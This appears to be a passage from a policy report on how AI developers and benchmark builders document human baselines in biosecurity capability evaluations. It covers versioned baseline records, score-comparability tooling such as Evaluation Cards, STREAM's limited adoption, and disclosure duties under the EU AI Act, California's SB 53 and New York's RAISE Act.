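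The last two lines of the note matter most for reused baselines. Unlike leaving the line out, writing "None known" for differences commits the writer to having checked. The line on earlier uses lets a reader see that a score has been in circulation since January 2025 without opening seven cards.

If a baseline is measured in time, the developer should also state whether people did the task or someone estimated its length. If people did it, the developer should state how many of those who tried succeeded. A two-hour baseline from three successes in ten attempts is very different from a researcher's estimate of two hours, but the two look the same in a chart.

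### What benchmark builders could supply

Every developer that uses a benchmark has to write roughly the same note, so it makes sense for the people who built the benchmark to write it once. They could publish it as a baseline record next to the questions, with its own version number, and developers could copy it and add only the line about differences.

The version number should change whenever the baseline does. If the builders find ten wrong answer keys and recalculate the human score, they change version 1 to version 2 and record the reason in a short log. A model report that cites "human baseline, version 1" is then still accurate, and readers can see that a newer figure exists. VCT has had at least three question sets, and such a record would show which human score belongs to which set.

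The record would be more useful if it included results for each question. A developer that uses only the text questions could then calculate the human score on those questions. Readers could also have checked Reflection AI's unsourced expert score for its text questions against a public record.

Publishing results for each question also carries a privacy risk, because a list of which specialist answered what could identify people in a group as small as SecureBio's 36 virologists. Builders could instead publish two separate tables, one with the share of people who answered each question correctly and one with each person's total score, unlinked to any name or field. The first is enough to recalculate an average on a subset, and the second gives the median, percentiles and spread on the full test. A developer who needed the 80th percentile on a subset would still have to ask the builders.

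The record should also include any warnings about the baseline. For example, model cards and research papers have repeated the score from FutureHouse's cloning baseline without FutureHouse's warning about it. If the warning were part of the text that developers copy, they could only omit it deliberately.

Builders can also publish the comparison themselves. SecureBio did this for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after about a week of access to two pre-release versions with the developer's biological content filter turned off. It wrote in its summary that the model exceeded "all expert human scores" on its tests of knowledge. One expert outscored the model on World-Class Biology, so SecureBio presumably meant the experts' average on each test. Even builders need to name the statistic when they write the comparison.

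### Evaluation Cards and score comparability

A provenance note describes the human side of a comparison, but the model's side can be just as uncertain. Evaluation Cards, a system Ghosh and colleagues released in June 2026, helps with the model's side by gathering results from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources into one record. The record has about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

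Each score has a path with up to five levels: the benchmark family, the composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the part of it used and the scoring rule. Ghosh and colleagues use the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 "on MATH". The full path shows that the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. If VCT scores had such paths, readers would immediately see that o3's 59% in the single-select format and the virologists' 22.1% in the multiple-response format aren't directly comparable, because their paths would differ.

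When at least two reports give scores for the same model that share a path, the comparability check flags any difference above 5% and lists the settings that differ, such as the number of worked examples the model saw. The list gives readers a first clue to why the scores differ.

The check can rarely compare results across organisations, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 cases. These cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest caution about small gaps between a model and a human baseline. A three-point lead over experts is weak evidence that a model outperforms them if another tester might score the model five points lower.

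Ghosh and colleagues note that the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling variation. The cloning test in LAB-Bench has 33 public questions, so two answers that changed by chance would move a score by six points and trigger the flag. The biology part of WMDP has more than 1,200 questions, so a four-point difference would probably be too large to be due to chance, but the system would not flag it.

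None of the system's checks examines a human baseline. The underlying framework has a group of items called "pilot & baselines", but the comparability check uses the scores and settings of model runs. The system could be extended by entering the human group as another row on the same path, with the time, tools and number of people as its settings. It could then automatically list the differences between the human test and the model's test.

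Automation would answer part of the objection about extra work, since the system extracts what developers and testers have already published, but it can't extract what nobody wrote down. Across the 635 benchmarks, the median share of documentation fields with any content was 10.7%. The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind the project, displays the percentage of a model's record that is fully specified on the model's page, and advises developers to treat a low number "as a backlog, not a verdict". The percentage may prompt a developer to fill in missing fields, but a high one wouldn't show that the missing details were unimportant.

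### Adoption and legal requirements

No AI developer appears to have publicly adopted STREAM. The leading developers know about it, because experts from frontier companies commented on drafts, and Reed and colleagues sent their ratings to the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. GovAI, the research organisation where some of the standard's creators work, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) only that its researchers "proposed" STREAM. A developer may still follow parts of it without naming it.

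The standard also seems to have no second version and no extension to cyber or AI research benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise it as testing methods improved. The first version includes preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the benchmark criteria isn't enough for such a trial.

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document the results, criteria, metrics and limitations. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise rigorous, reproducible evaluations and send a model report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could reasonably ask about a human baseline on those grounds, but the code has no specific rule on disclosing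 who took a test or under which conditions. Signatories also only have to publish a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful to outside readers because it requires publication. With each new frontier model, large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. They don't have to describe the people behind a human score. They may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike under STREAM's attestation, no independent body checks what the developer withheld.

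The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly used an inflated expert score to claim that its model was safe might break this rule. One that borrowed a poorly documented score without checking it could probably plead good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure duties and, like the California law, no specific rule on human baselines.
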